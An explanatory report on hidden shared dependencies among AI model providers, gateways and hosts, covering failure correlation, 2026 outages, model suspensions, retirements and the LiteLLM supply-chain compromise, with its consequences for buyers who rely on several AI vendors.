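# Hidden shared dependencies beneath apparent AI provider diversity

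## What makes two AI suppliers independent?

Many organisations buy artificial intelligence from more than one company so that if one supplier fails, they can keep working with another. This protects them only to the extent that the suppliers are independent, meaning that whatever makes one fail does not affect the other. But AI companies buy much of what they sell from other suppliers. Two competing products may run on the same model, in the same data centre, on chips from the same manufacturer, and the buyer cannot see this from either invoice. A hidden shared dependency is a component that several suppliers need without their common customer knowing it.

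Suppose an insurer buys AI assistants from two rival vendors. Staff use the first to summarise claims and the second when the first is down. For large claims, both assistants write a summary, and a clerk looks for disagreements. One morning both assistants stop, and the insurer learns that they had been sending text to the same model. Each product was a wrapper, a product whose main AI function is a call to another company's model. Although the insurer had contracts with two vendors, both assistants depended on one model.

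### The path of a request

A clerk pastes a claim into the assistant. The vendor's software adds its own instructions and sends the text to a provider, a company that serves a foundation model to customers, usually through an API (an interface that other software calls). Foundation models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, are large models trained on broad data and adapted or called for many uses. Some products first send the text through a gateway, which is software or a service that passes requests to several providers through one interface. A gateway that also chooses the model is a router.

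The provider may own or rent the computers that run the model. The company or facility whose computers run the model is the host. Inference software on those computers loads the trained model onto accelerators and produces the answer. Accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

GitHub's documentation for its coding assistant, Copilot, lists three hosts for the Claude models it offers: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google also makes a rival model. An earlier version of the same page lists two models, Raptor mini and Goldeneye, which GitHub describes as OpenAI models that Microsoft has trained further. A developer who switches from an OpenAI model to Goldeneye for a second opinion is therefore still using an OpenAI model.

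An upstream dependency is anything a supplier needs from someone else to deliver its product. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats these dependencies as a network rather than a chain, because one company often occupies several positions at once. A cloud company, for example, may rent out computers, train models and sell finished applications. Two firms that compete for the same customers can therefore be supplier and buyer elsewhere in the network, so competition between them is weak evidence that they are independent.

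### Where the model comes from

The developer may also have derived the model from another one. A fine-tune is made by training an existing model, called the base model, further on a smaller set of data. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. All of these models also depend on training data and on the firms that collect and label it.

Safety classifiers, separate models that screen requests or answers for forbidden content, are partly a product of this history and partly a component of the live request. Either the provider or the vendor may run them. GitHub warns Copilot customers that Anthropic retains Claude Fable 5 prompts and outputs to operate such classifiers. Copilot also has its own content filters, so a single request may pass through both companies' screens.

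*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) represents this ancestry as a directed graph, with arrows running from each model or dataset to whatever developers made from it. The maker of a component usually knows its immediate sources and sometimes the sources of those, but rarely the whole graph. In one of the paper's examples, a firm fine-tunes a base model on a new dataset without knowing that the dataset derives from the base model's training data. The firm believes it has added new evidence, but the dataset partly repeats what the base model was trained on, and the resulting model may be overconfident where the two overlap.

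Hopkins and colleagues compare the finished model to a blended soup, because nobody can easily tell from the model alone which ingredients produced which behaviour. This makes a model's ancestry harder to change than its hosting, since a vendor can move a fine-tuned model to another data centre but cannot remove the base model from it.

### Three kinds of failure

**Loss of service** is a failure in which the product stops, through an outage or because someone withdraws access. On 3 September 2026 ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down for part of the same morning. Cursor, a coding product that used more than one provider, went down too, and 9to5Google reported that it had confirmed the outage was due to the failures of Grok and Claude. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, Claude and Grok began to fail within minutes of each other and OpenAI's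 services more than an hour later, but the companies' explanations did not settle whether the outages had a common cause. Cursor's outage is good evidence that an outage passes from provider to product, but the timing of the providers' failures is poor evidence that they share a component.

AI providers have suppliers of their own. Anthropic's *Claude.ai, Claude Code, API, and console are experiencing degraded service* reports that an error at an upstream provider exposed a fault in Anthropic's own infrastructure and triggered a disruption of about two and a half hours to Claude's app, API and coding tool.

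**Shared error** is a failure in which several products keep running but give the same wrong answer or the same wrong refusal. If both of the insurer's assistants use the same model, and that model reverses the meaning of an exclusion clause, both summaries may contain the mistake. The clerk who looks for disagreements will then find none. The second assistant makes matters slightly worse, because its agreement looks like confirmation.

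An early case of one wrong answer spreading to many customers occurred on the web in 2016. *Analyzing Third Party Service Dependencies in Modern Web Services* (Kashaf, Sekar and Agarwal, 2020) describes how GlobalSign, a company that certifies the identity of websites, misconfigured its checking service. The service kept running but reported valid certificates as revoked. Users could not reach secure pages at Dropbox, the Guardian and SoundCloud, and the problem lasted more than a week because other computers had stored the wrong answers. The supplier's error became a loss of service for those websites, so one kind of failure can turn into another as it passes from supplier to customer.

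**Compromise** is a failure in which an attacker steals from a system or tampers with it. Suppose the insurer's two vendors use the same gateway, and an intruder breaks into it. The intruder can read claim files from both products while both keep answering promptly and correctly, so tests of uptime and accuracy would miss the breach. An attack that only floods a supplier with traffic is a loss of service rather than a compromise.

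Whether two suppliers are independent depends on which failure the buyer fears. If two products run the same model in different data centres owned by different companies, a fire in one building would stop only one product, but a flaw in the model would appear in both.

| What two products share | Loss of service | Shared error | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, in separate data centres | A fire stops one product; withdrawal of the model stops both | Likely in both | Theft at one host exposes one product; tampering with the model affects both |
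| One data centre, with different models | A fire stops both | The building adds no common source of error | An intruder in the facility may reach both |
| One gateway, with different models and hosts | An outage stops both, unless the vendors can bypass the gateway | Small, unless the gateway alters or filters requests | An intruder in the gateway may reach both |
| One safety classifier, with different models | An outage stops both, if neither will answer without the classifier | The same wrong refusals | Theft exposes both, if the classifier's operator stores requests |

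### Common causes

Common-cause failure is the failure of several components from one shared cause. It matters because a buyer who signs with a second supplier hopes that the two will fail independently. If each supplier is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and an outage at one makes an outage at the other no more likely, both will be down together for 1% of 1% of the time. That is 0.01%, or about 53 minutes a year.

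If a tenth of each supplier's downtime instead comes from a cause they share, such as a data centre that both rent, each is still down 1% of the time and its own record looks the same. But the shared cause alone now stops both for almost nine hours a year. The buyer expected less than an hour a year with neither supplier working, but with chance overlaps the total is about nine and a half hours, some eleven times as much. Failure correlation measures how far two systems fail on the same occasions, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always fail together. In this example it is only about 0.1. The second supplier is still well worth having, since it covers about 78 of the 88 hours a year that the first is down. Formulas for joint failure extend this calculation to more suppliers and more causes.

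The extreme case is a single point of failure, one component whose failure disables every alternative a buyer has. If all of the downtime comes from one shared component, the second supplier gives no protection against outages, and the insurer is back to 88 hours of downtime.

The same reasoning applies to mistakes. Suppose each assistant misreads 1,000 of 100,000 claims (1%). If their mistakes were unrelated, both would misread about ten of the same claims. If both products ran on one model, that number could approach 1,000. Researchers who study algorithmic monoculture examine what happens when buyers throughout a society depend on the same model.

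### Two carriers in one tunnel

Telecommunications companies had hidden shared dependencies long before AI vendors did. On 18 July 2001 a freight train derailed and caught fire in the Howard Street Tunnel under Baltimore. *Effects of Catastrophic Events on Transportation System Management and Operations* (Carter, Howard and colleagues, 2002), a case study for the US Department of Transportation, reported that the tunnel also housed a pipe of fibre-optic cable serving seven of the biggest American internet companies. The fire burned through the pipe and slowed service from WorldCom, Metromedia Fiber Network and PSINet. The Hearst Corporation lost its e-mail, and the US embassy in Zambia had trouble with its own. A customer with one line from WorldCom and another from PSINet could still have had both lines in that pipe.

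"Everybody thinks they have redundancy," an executive at a cable-repair firm told the Baltimore Sun, which Donelan (2001) quoted on a mailing list for network operators.

CSX, the railway that owned the tunnel, had a different problem that day. It had a separate route over a competitor's tracks, but that line was already close to full. According to Carter and colleagues, it took six diverted trains a day, while the tunnel had been carrying an estimated 28 to 32. A fully independent backup can still be too small, which matters for AI too if a failed provider's customers all turn to the same rival at once.

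The kind of sharing seen in Baltimore is common in the United States. In *InterTubes*, Durairajan, Barford and colleagues (2015) mapped the long-distance fibre of 20 internet companies there, using the companies' own maps and public records such as permits and lease agreements. They found 542 conduits, the tubes or trenches that hold the cable. At least two companies shared 89.67% of them, and at least four shared 53.50%. Twelve conduits each carried cable from more than 17 of the 20 companies. Companies share conduits mostly because laying cable in an existing trench is much cheaper than digging a new one, but also because mountains and other obstacles limit the available routes.

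Two findings from the study carry over to AI. Documents listed 18 companies in the conduit between Portland and Seattle, but Durairajan and colleagues inferred 13 more by tracing actual internet traffic. Suddenlink had cable across much of the country, but this did not make it independent, because it had few ways to route around certain crowded conduits. The study measures exposure and does not count failures. Durairajan and colleagues call their map incomplete, and they consider a break-up of the whole US network very unlikely.

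### The attack on Dyn

The web's best-known case involved a shared supplier, Dyn, rather than a shared building or cable. Dyn ran domain name service (DNS) for other firms. DNS turns a website's name into the numerical address a computer needs to reach it. Attackers began to flood Dyn's servers with traffic from many sources on 21 October 2016, at about 11:10 UTC according to a Dyn statement that Krebs on Security (2016) reported that day. At the height of the attack, queries from about 75% of the measuring points of ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, went unanswered. Twitter, Spotify and Reddit were among the sites affected, and slides by Kashaf and colleagues put the total at 178,000 domains. A site whose own machines were working could still be unreachable, because browsers could not look up its address.

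Some victims had never been Dyn customers. Pinterest delivered its pages through Fastly, which stores copies of web content close to users, and Fastly used Dyn. Kashaf and colleagues call Pinterest's link to Dyn an indirect dependency. They define a dependency as critical if the customer loses the service whenever the supplier is down, so a dependency is not critical if the customer has a second working supplier for the same service. After the attack, Twitter made its dependency on Dyn non-critical by adding its own name servers.

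Counting only direct customers can greatly understate how many depend on a supplier. Kashaf and colleagues examined the 100,000 most popular websites in 2020 and found that about 1% relied directly on a DNS company called DNSMadeEasy. But DigiCert, the largest certifier of websites, relied critically on DNSMadeEasy, and including that link raised the figure to 25%.

The attack was widely publicized but changed little. Critical dependence on outside suppliers rose slightly between 2016 and 2020, by between 1% and 4.7%, and in 2020 89% of the sites depended critically on an outside company for DNS, content delivery or certificate checks. *Evidence of Decreasing Internet Entropy* (Bates, Bowers and colleagues, 2021) likewise found that DNS hosting became more concentrated in a few cloud companies between 2011 and 2018.

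Kashaf and colleagues could trace these links from a single location on the US East Coast because anyone can query DNS records and website certificates. The links between AI companies are harder to see. Cen and colleagues had to assemble theirs from more than 13,000 news articles, press releases, company blogs and similar documents, and they warn that such sources leave out private deals.

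## How many models stand behind the AI products on sale?

Companies sell many more AI products than there are foundation models to run them. Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) put Anthropic's share of business use of such models at 32%, OpenAI's at 25% and Google's at 20%, a total of 77%. A buyer who chooses several products without asking what they run on will therefore often choose the same model provider twice.

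### What a wrapper adds

A wrapper is the vendor's own software built around a call to the model. The vendor writes instructions that go out with every request, such as "summarise the claim in five lines and quote the policy clause that decides it". Retrieval software searches the insurer's files and adds the relevant passages to the request, because the insurer's policies were not in the model's training data. The clerk reads and corrects the summary in an interface, and the vendor logs requests and answers so that someone can later check what happened.

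A buyer may value these parts more than the model. Ordinary code in the wrapper can catch some of the model's mistakes, for instance by rejecting a summary whose total differs from the sum of the invoices. But that code cannot write the summary, so when the provider goes down, the product stops unless the vendor has another model ready. If the model tends to misread exclusion clauses, good retrieval can find the right clause but won't correct the misreading. An intruder who steals requests from the provider also gets every document that the retrieval software pasted into them, and could steal the same data from the vendor's log.

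Two products built on the same model will still make some different mistakes. For example, one vendor may search an out-of-date policy or write instructions that leave out deductibles. So when two products disagree, the buyer cannot conclude that they run on different models.

### Fixed models, menus and automatic switching

Some products always use the model the vendor chose, and the customer may never learn which one it is. Others, such as GitHub's Copilot, let users choose from several. On 16 July 2026, a fault at an upstream provider caused errors for Copilot users who had selected Claude Fable 5. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) reports an average error rate of 1.4% over four and a half hours, with a peak of 30.85%. Copilot's other models kept working almost normally, so users could avoid the errors by switching to one of them or to Auto, which lets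 Copilot pick the model. Customers of a product that used only Fable 5 would have had to wait for the fault to be fixed.

A model menu lets users avoid a provider only in the features it controls. When Copilot dropped OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from chat and code completion in June 2026, it kept the model in code review, according to GitHub's *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex deprecated* (2026). A developer who had switched to Claude in the chat window could still have been relying on OpenAI for reviews. A vendor's own model may also derive from another company's, as Copilot's Goldeneye does. UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models* reports that Cursor built its Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

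Automatic switching keeps a product running but can undo a cross-check. Suppose one of the insurer's assistants normally uses Claude and falls back on GPT, while the other always uses GPT. When Claude fails, both run on GPT. The clerk still sees two summaries and gets no warning that both now come from the same model.

### How the market divides

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google receive 88% of what companies spend on model APIs, according to a widely quoted figure. It appears to come from the end-of-year report by Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm. Menlo has invested in Anthropic in several funding rounds (TechBriefly, 2025), and Anthropic ranks first in Menlo's surveys. The figure may still be right, but a buyer should not treat it as a neutral count.

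The mid-2025 figures come from a Menlo survey of 150 technical leaders at AI start-ups and large enterprises, according to Menlo's press release, *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025). They cover larger US companies and financially successful start-ups but leave out consumer products, according to heise online's *Changing of the guard*. If the shares were simple counts of respondents, chance alone could move the share of each of the top three providers by about seven percentage points in either direction. The survey is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, but better evidence that a few providers held most of this market.

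By the end of 2025 Menlo put Anthropic at 40%, according to Aigazine. Accounts of these surveys variously call the percentages shares of usage, adoption or spending, but a provider that charges high prices will have a larger share of spending than of requests. Estimates of the total market vary even more. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four widely cited figures from 2025 and finds a fortyfold range between them, partly because some cover the United States and others the world. The 89% in a headline from The Information, *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*, is not comparable with the 88% figure because it covers only the revenue of start-ups and so leaves out Google.

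Even rough market shares show how easily a buyer's AI products can end up sharing a provider. Suppose that each product uses one provider, and that vendors choose providers at random in proportion to Menlo's mid-2025 shares, with Meta's Llama at 9% and everyone else small. Two products have about a 21% chance of sharing a provider. The chance that at least two products share one is just over half among three products and about 78% among four. The real chances may be higher, because vendors who sell to the same trade test models on similar tasks and may well choose the same one.

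Market shares are a poor guide to any particular product, however. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said in August 2026 that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. A year earlier, Menlo had put OpenAI's share of the business market at a quarter. Two products that share a provider may also use different models, so if the provider withdraws one model, only one of the products may be affected.

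### A change of owner at Cursor

SpaceX, which owns the rival AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November, the latest date its contract allowed. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. Until 12 November, Cursor would keep the models it had but receive no new ones. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken contracts with it.

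OpenAI never cut off Cursor's access. On 12 November it extended that access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor to Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that the product gained the whole GPT-6 family, including the flagship, Astra, and that OpenAI obtained stronger protections over the use of its models and their outputs.

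Cursor's customers had nevertheless spent three months planning around a dispute between two other companies. Developers could have kept OpenAI's models after a cutoff by entering their own API key. But Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* that a personal key would not have restored some of Cursor's most convenient features, because they use models that Cursor itself supplies.

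Anthropic had already restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, another coding tool, in June 2025 amid reports that OpenAI might buy it, according to AI Central's *Access Revoked*. In both cases the provider's models kept working for everyone else. A buyer with two products that relied on OpenAI would have lost OpenAI's models in only one of them, because the provider was ending a contract rather than withdrawing a model. Sharing a provider is therefore less of a risk when the provider cuts off one product than when it has an outage.

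### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to block access by foreign nationals, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for everyone. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report from Amazon researchers that described a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

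The order soon affected products sold by other companies. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot the same day. Vercel, which runs a gateway, also suspended it for all users and said in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know "if or when" access would return. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access resumed on 1 July, about 18 days after the suspension began.

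Buying the same model through a second cloud company would not have helped. The Tech Portal reports that Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry were still restoring access after Anthropic's own services had reopened. Switching to an older Claude model would have helped, because the order covered only the two new ones. Copilot and Vercel kept offering the rest of Anthropic's models throughout.

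Fable 5 came back with new safety classifiers, which block any prompt they link to the reported bypass and send it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, warned Vercel's customers that some routine coding and debugging might trigger the classifiers and advised them to set up a fallback model. A vendor that had tested its product on Fable 5 in June could therefore see different behaviour in July, although the model itself had not changed.

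Anthropic argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws, and that applying the government's standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in arguing this. If it was right, though, the same order could have withdrawn several providers' models on one evening, and a contract with a second provider would have been no protection.

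### When a provider retires a model

Retirement is the most predictable way to lose a model, because providers publish dates in advance. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would remove GPT-5, o3 and several related models from its API on 11 December 2026. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) explains that requests naming these models after that date return an error and are not redirected to newer ones. Fine-tunes stop working on the same day as their base model. A vendor can keep its training examples but must train and test a new fine-tune on another model.

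From 1 December 2026, Google redirects requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models instead of returning an error, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). Products that use the older models keep running, but their answers, speed and costs change. This is better than an error for a buyer who fears losing service, but it may be worse for one who has tested a product's accuracy, because the new model can make new mistakes while the product appears to work normally.

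Vendors may also drop a model before its maker does. Copilot stopped offering GPT-5.2 for most uses in June 2026, but by December OpenAI had still not set a date for shutting it down in the API. On 1 September Copilot retired six more models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Raptor mini and four versions of Claude. GitHub (2026) had announced this a month earlier. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host. Two products built on the same model may therefore lose it months apart, giving a customer of both time to move work from one to the other.

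### Tracing Claude in defence contracts

In early 2026 a political dispute forced some companies to check whether the products they used relied on Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused. In March the department declared Claude a supply-chain risk and ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

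Contractors then had to find out where they used Claude. Mondaq's *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live*, a guide for contractors, describes requests that they identify and remove Anthropic's products and certify that they no longer use them. The procurement rules behind the requests also require contractors to make reasonable inquiries and to report any covered use within three business days of finding it. Large contractors passed the demands down to their subcontractors, sometimes on their own forms.

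The dispute forced contractors to trace their use of Claude, but how far they had to look depended on the request. Different offices of the department sent forms with different scopes, deadlines and wording. A contractor can search its own subscriptions for Claude, but to find it inside a document-review tool bought from another company, it has to ask that vendor, who may have to ask a supplier.

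The department had relied on two separate laws, and in March a federal judge in California suspended the designation made under one of them. The designation under the other law stayed in force, and *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that an appeals court upheld it on 25 September. That designation covers work on the department's contracts, and the government acknowledged in court that contractors could still use Claude for commercial work elsewhere.

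If both of a contractor's approved tools ran on Claude, it could use neither on a defence contract. The effect was much like an outage, even though Claude was working. The Fable 5 order prompted a similar search in June. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether sales platforms or coding tools used by staff abroad could call the suspended models, and to record which substitute they used and when.

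### Can vendors simply change models?

Vendors can reduce the risk from these shared dependencies to some extent by replacing one model with another. TecAdmin's guide to the GPT-5 retirement says that most code needs only a change of model name. When Copilot users lost Fable 5, they kept working with other models the same evening. OpenAI served only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, so most Cursor customers would hardly have noticed a cutoff.

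Changing the model name takes minutes, but the rest of the work depends on the product. GPT-5 accepts a "minimal" setting that limits how much it reasons before answering. Its successors do not, so a program that uses the setting needs editing. GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI's suggested replacement for GPT-5 mini, can call other software only through a newer version of OpenAI's interface. It also costs four times as much as GPT-5 mini for the text a program sends and 2.5 times as much for the text the program gets back. These changes arise when switching between one company's models, and switching to a competitor usually means adapting to a different interface as well.

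Testing takes longer than editing. The insurer's vendor would need to run old claims through the new model and compare the summaries with ones that people had checked. It might also have to rewrite instructions tailored to the old model and confirm that other programs could still read the output. OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-5 changed during the notice period. TecAdmin listed GPT-6.1 Sol in mid-November and GPT-6.2 Sol by 1 December. A vendor that had finished testing the first would have had to decide whether to start again.

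Copilot's business customers control which models their staff can use, so an administrator may also need to approve the replacement. Data-handling terms can differ between models too. Anthropic kept requests to Fable 5 for up to 30 days but kept no requests to Copilot's other Claude models, so a hospital or law firm might be able to use those models but not Fable 5.

Whether all this work is a problem depends on how much notice the vendor gets.

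| Event in 2026 | Notice | What customers lost | What they could still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan to leave Cursor | 76 days | No existing models, because OpenAI reversed its decision | All existing models in Cursor |
| Suspension of Fable 5 | None | Fable 5, through every host, for about 18 days | Other Claude models and competing models |
| Defense Department's exclusion of Claude | Up to 180 days | Claude, for work on the department's contracts | Competing models; Claude for other work |
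| Retirement of GPT-5 and o3 | Six months | The models and all their fine-tunes | Newer OpenAI models and competing models |

A vendor that starts testing substitutes when notice arrives could manage in every case except the second, the Fable 5 order. After that order, only vendors that had already prepared a substitute could switch at once.

When one vendor prepares to switch providers, that does not create enough capacity for every vendor to switch. If requests were divided according to Menlo's mid-2025 shares and all of Anthropic's models stopped, the other providers would need to handle 47% more requests to take on all of its customers. If those customers went only to OpenAI and Google, those two would need to handle 71% more. The railway whose tunnel burned in Baltimore could reroute only about a fifth of its trains over a competitor's tracks, and AI providers' spare capacity is also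 limited by the number of computers they have.

There are signs that capacity is tight. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reports that a week after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic was preparing to remove it from ordinary subscriptions and charge by use. It also reports that an Anthropic engineer said the model would come back to standard plans when "capacity allows". When OpenAI announced that it would leave Cursor, an Anthropic co-founder promised to keep adding computing power for Claude there, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. Neither case shows how much spare capacity a provider keeps in case a competitor fails.

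The withdrawals of 2026 did not test this either. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it was withdrawn, so few vendors can have built products that depended on it, and its users could return to the models they had used the week before. Suddenly losing a model that thousands of products had relied on for a year would be a much harder test. A vendor can prepare by paying a second provider to reserve capacity, but one whose fallback is only a line in its code will have to compete for capacity with every other vendor that is switching.

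## Do gateways remove a common point of failure or add one?

A vendor that wants a second model ready needs an account with another provider, code for that provider's interface and a rule for when to switch. A gateway supplies most of this, so even a small vendor can have a fallback. But every request then passes through the gateway, including those sent to the backup. This arrangement usually still helps with outages, because the gateway can send requests to another provider when one fails. However, it leaves the vendor more exposed to theft and tampering, since an intruder in the gateway can reach the traffic to every provider.

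### What happens inside a gateway

The vendor's program sends each request to a single address, with a key the gateway issued. The gateway checks this key, picks an account with one of the providers, attaches that account's key and forwards the request. It then returns the answer and records how much text went each way, for billing. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe these steps in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* and add that many gateways spread requests over several accounts and avoid any that are failing.

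A gateway can respond to a failed request by retrying it or by sending it elsewhere. OpenRouter, which runs a commercial gateway, first tries other providers of the same model and then any other models the customer has listed. OpenRouter's *Uptime Optimization* says the gateway chooses among providers by their current speed, error rates and availability. Customers can also set the order of providers themselves or forbid backups, according to documentation from Pydantic, which makes tools for building AI software.

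Fallbacks to another host and to another model are both useful. On 13 February 2026, GPT models stopped responding at OpenAI for an hour and a quarter, while Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service kept serving them, according to Pingoru's *Relevance AI incident* (2026). A fallback to another host would have been enough. In June, a US government order made Claude Fable 5 unavailable on every host, so only a fallback to a different model would have worked.

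But a common interface does not make models interchangeable. Anthropic has a compatibility layer that lets developers use Claude with requests written for OpenAI's software, but AI Engineer's *Model Routing and LLM Gateways* points out that this layer ignores the setting that fixes the format of an answer. If the insurer's vendor relied on that setting, a fallback to Claude through this layer might return summaries that the vendor's program could not read. The vendor would discover the problem during an outage unless it had tested the fallback.

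A router adds another possible source of error because it also chooses the model. It may use a small model to estimate how hard each request is, then send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. If it misclassifies a complicated claim as simple, the insurer gets a weaker summary and no error message. Two products that use the same router could share that error even though several good models were available to both.

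### Running a gateway or renting one

LiteLLM is free software that a buyer or vendor runs itself. It gives programs a single way to call more than 100 model APIs, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. A developer can build it into a program as a library or run it as a server that many programs share. The library adds no separate server that could go down, but the developer has to trust its code and every update.

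OpenRouter runs the servers and normally holds the provider accounts too. This saves its customers work, but a customer with no accounts of its own has no other way to reach the models when OpenRouter fails.

Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry let a customer use models from several developers through its existing cloud account. The cloud company often hosts the models too. These services do not necessarily switch models automatically when one fails, so the customer may have to write its own fallback rules. If all the models the customer uses run in the same cloud, a failure of that cloud or a lock on the customer's account can cut off access to all of them.

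| Gateway | Who normally holds the provider keys | What it can protect against | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, run by the buyer | The buyer | A provider's outage; withdrawal of a model | Tampered updates; theft of many keys from one machine; failure of the buyer's own server, if it uses one |
| OpenRouter | OpenRouter | A provider's outage; withdrawal of a model | OpenRouter's outages; exposure of all requests if an intruder gets in |
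| Bedrock or Foundry | Nobody, since the cloud account replaces them | An outage at a developer's own service; withdrawal of a model | Outages of the cloud; loss or theft of the cloud account |

None of the three protects against shared error by itself, because someone still has to arrange for two models to read the same claim.

### OpenRouter's outages

On 17 February 2026 OpenRouter began rejecting its customers' requests because it could no longer check their keys. It normally looks up keys in another company's cache, which holds a fast temporary copy of part of OpenRouter's database. The cache dropped its connections and lost its entries, so every lookup went to the database, which could not keep up. OpenRouter (2026) reports that about 20% of requests failed for 13 minutes and 80–90% for the next 25. The cache failed again two days later, and nearly all requests failed for 29 minutes.

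Switching to another model could not help, because the fault was in OpenRouter's own customer authentication, not in any provider's model. Many customers received the message "User not found", and some spent the outage looking for mistakes in their own settings. A program set to switch to a backup only after a server error would have treated the message as a bad key and not switched.

OpenRouter misread the first outage too. Attackers were flooding its servers with traffic that morning, so its engineers blamed the attack and strengthened their defences. They found the real cause only when the cache failed again without an attack. OpenRouter has since changed the error message and limited how many lookups can reach the database at once. It promises protection from outages elsewhere, and it acknowledged that an outage of its own "undercuts that promise".

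An earlier failure had a similar cause. On 28 August 2025 OpenRouter was down for about 50 minutes because a database it depended on failed, according to gitmagic in *OpenRouter Service Disruptions and Recovery on August 28, 2025*. In July 2026 OpenRouter announced half an hour of database maintenance and promised that requests to models would continue as normal (*Scheduled Database Maintenance*). This suggests it had made model requests less dependent on the database, although planned maintenance is an easier test than a sudden failure.

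Providers' own outages can be much longer than a gateway's. On 23 July 2026, a network maintenance failure at one of OpenAI's suppliers caused errors in ChatGPT and the API over almost seven hours, according to OpenAI (2026). IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report January 2026* (2026) counts 24 incidents at Anthropic in that month, totalling about 89 hours. Pingoru's *OpenRouter Outage History* counts seven outages at OpenRouter from mid-April 2026, totalling 7 hours 13 minutes, more than a third of it from a fault in video generation and batch jobs. These tallies are not strictly comparable, because many of Anthropic's incidents affected only certain models or features and both companies' figures depend on what they chose to report. Still, they suggest that a gateway can prevent far more downtime than it causes.

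If two providers are each down for about 88 hours a year at unrelated times, as in the first section's example, a gateway could cut a vendor's yearly downtime from 88 hours to about six. This assumes that the gateway always switches correctly but is itself down for five hours a year. The remaining 53 minutes are when both providers are down. The gateway would have to be down for about 87 hours a year before the vendor was better off without it.

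The insurer's position is different because it already has two vendors. If each vendor used a different provider directly, both assistants would be down at the same time for only 53 minutes a year. If both vendors adopt the same gateway, each assistant becomes far more reliable, but both are down at the same time for almost six hours a year. Adopting the gateway is sensible for each vendor, but it gives the insurer a new shared dependency.

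### The LiteLLM compromise

In March 2026 attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM through Trivy, a security tool that scans software for known weaknesses. Attackers had already tampered with Trivy in a campaign that Datadog Security Labs attributes to a group called TeamPCP. LiteLLM's automated system for testing and publishing its software ran Trivy and, according to JFrog, always fetched the newest version.

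Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, believe that the attackers got LiteLLM's publishing credentials through the tampered Trivy scanner. In *Security Townhall Updates*, they blame three weaknesses: the company had not locked Trivy to a specific version, all its build steps shared one environment, and the credentials in that environment stayed valid for a long time.

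The attackers used the credentials to upload two versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index from which most developers install Python software. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. Engineers at FutureSearch, an AI research company, noticed the second when a bug in the malicious code crashed one of their machines. They had not chosen to install that version, which arrived as a component of an add-on for Cursor, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

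LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) shows that the malicious versions went up on 24 March. Some reports date the attack to 27 March, possibly because the company last revised the main text of its notice that day, or because the same campaign hit telnyx, an unrelated package for telephone software, on that date.

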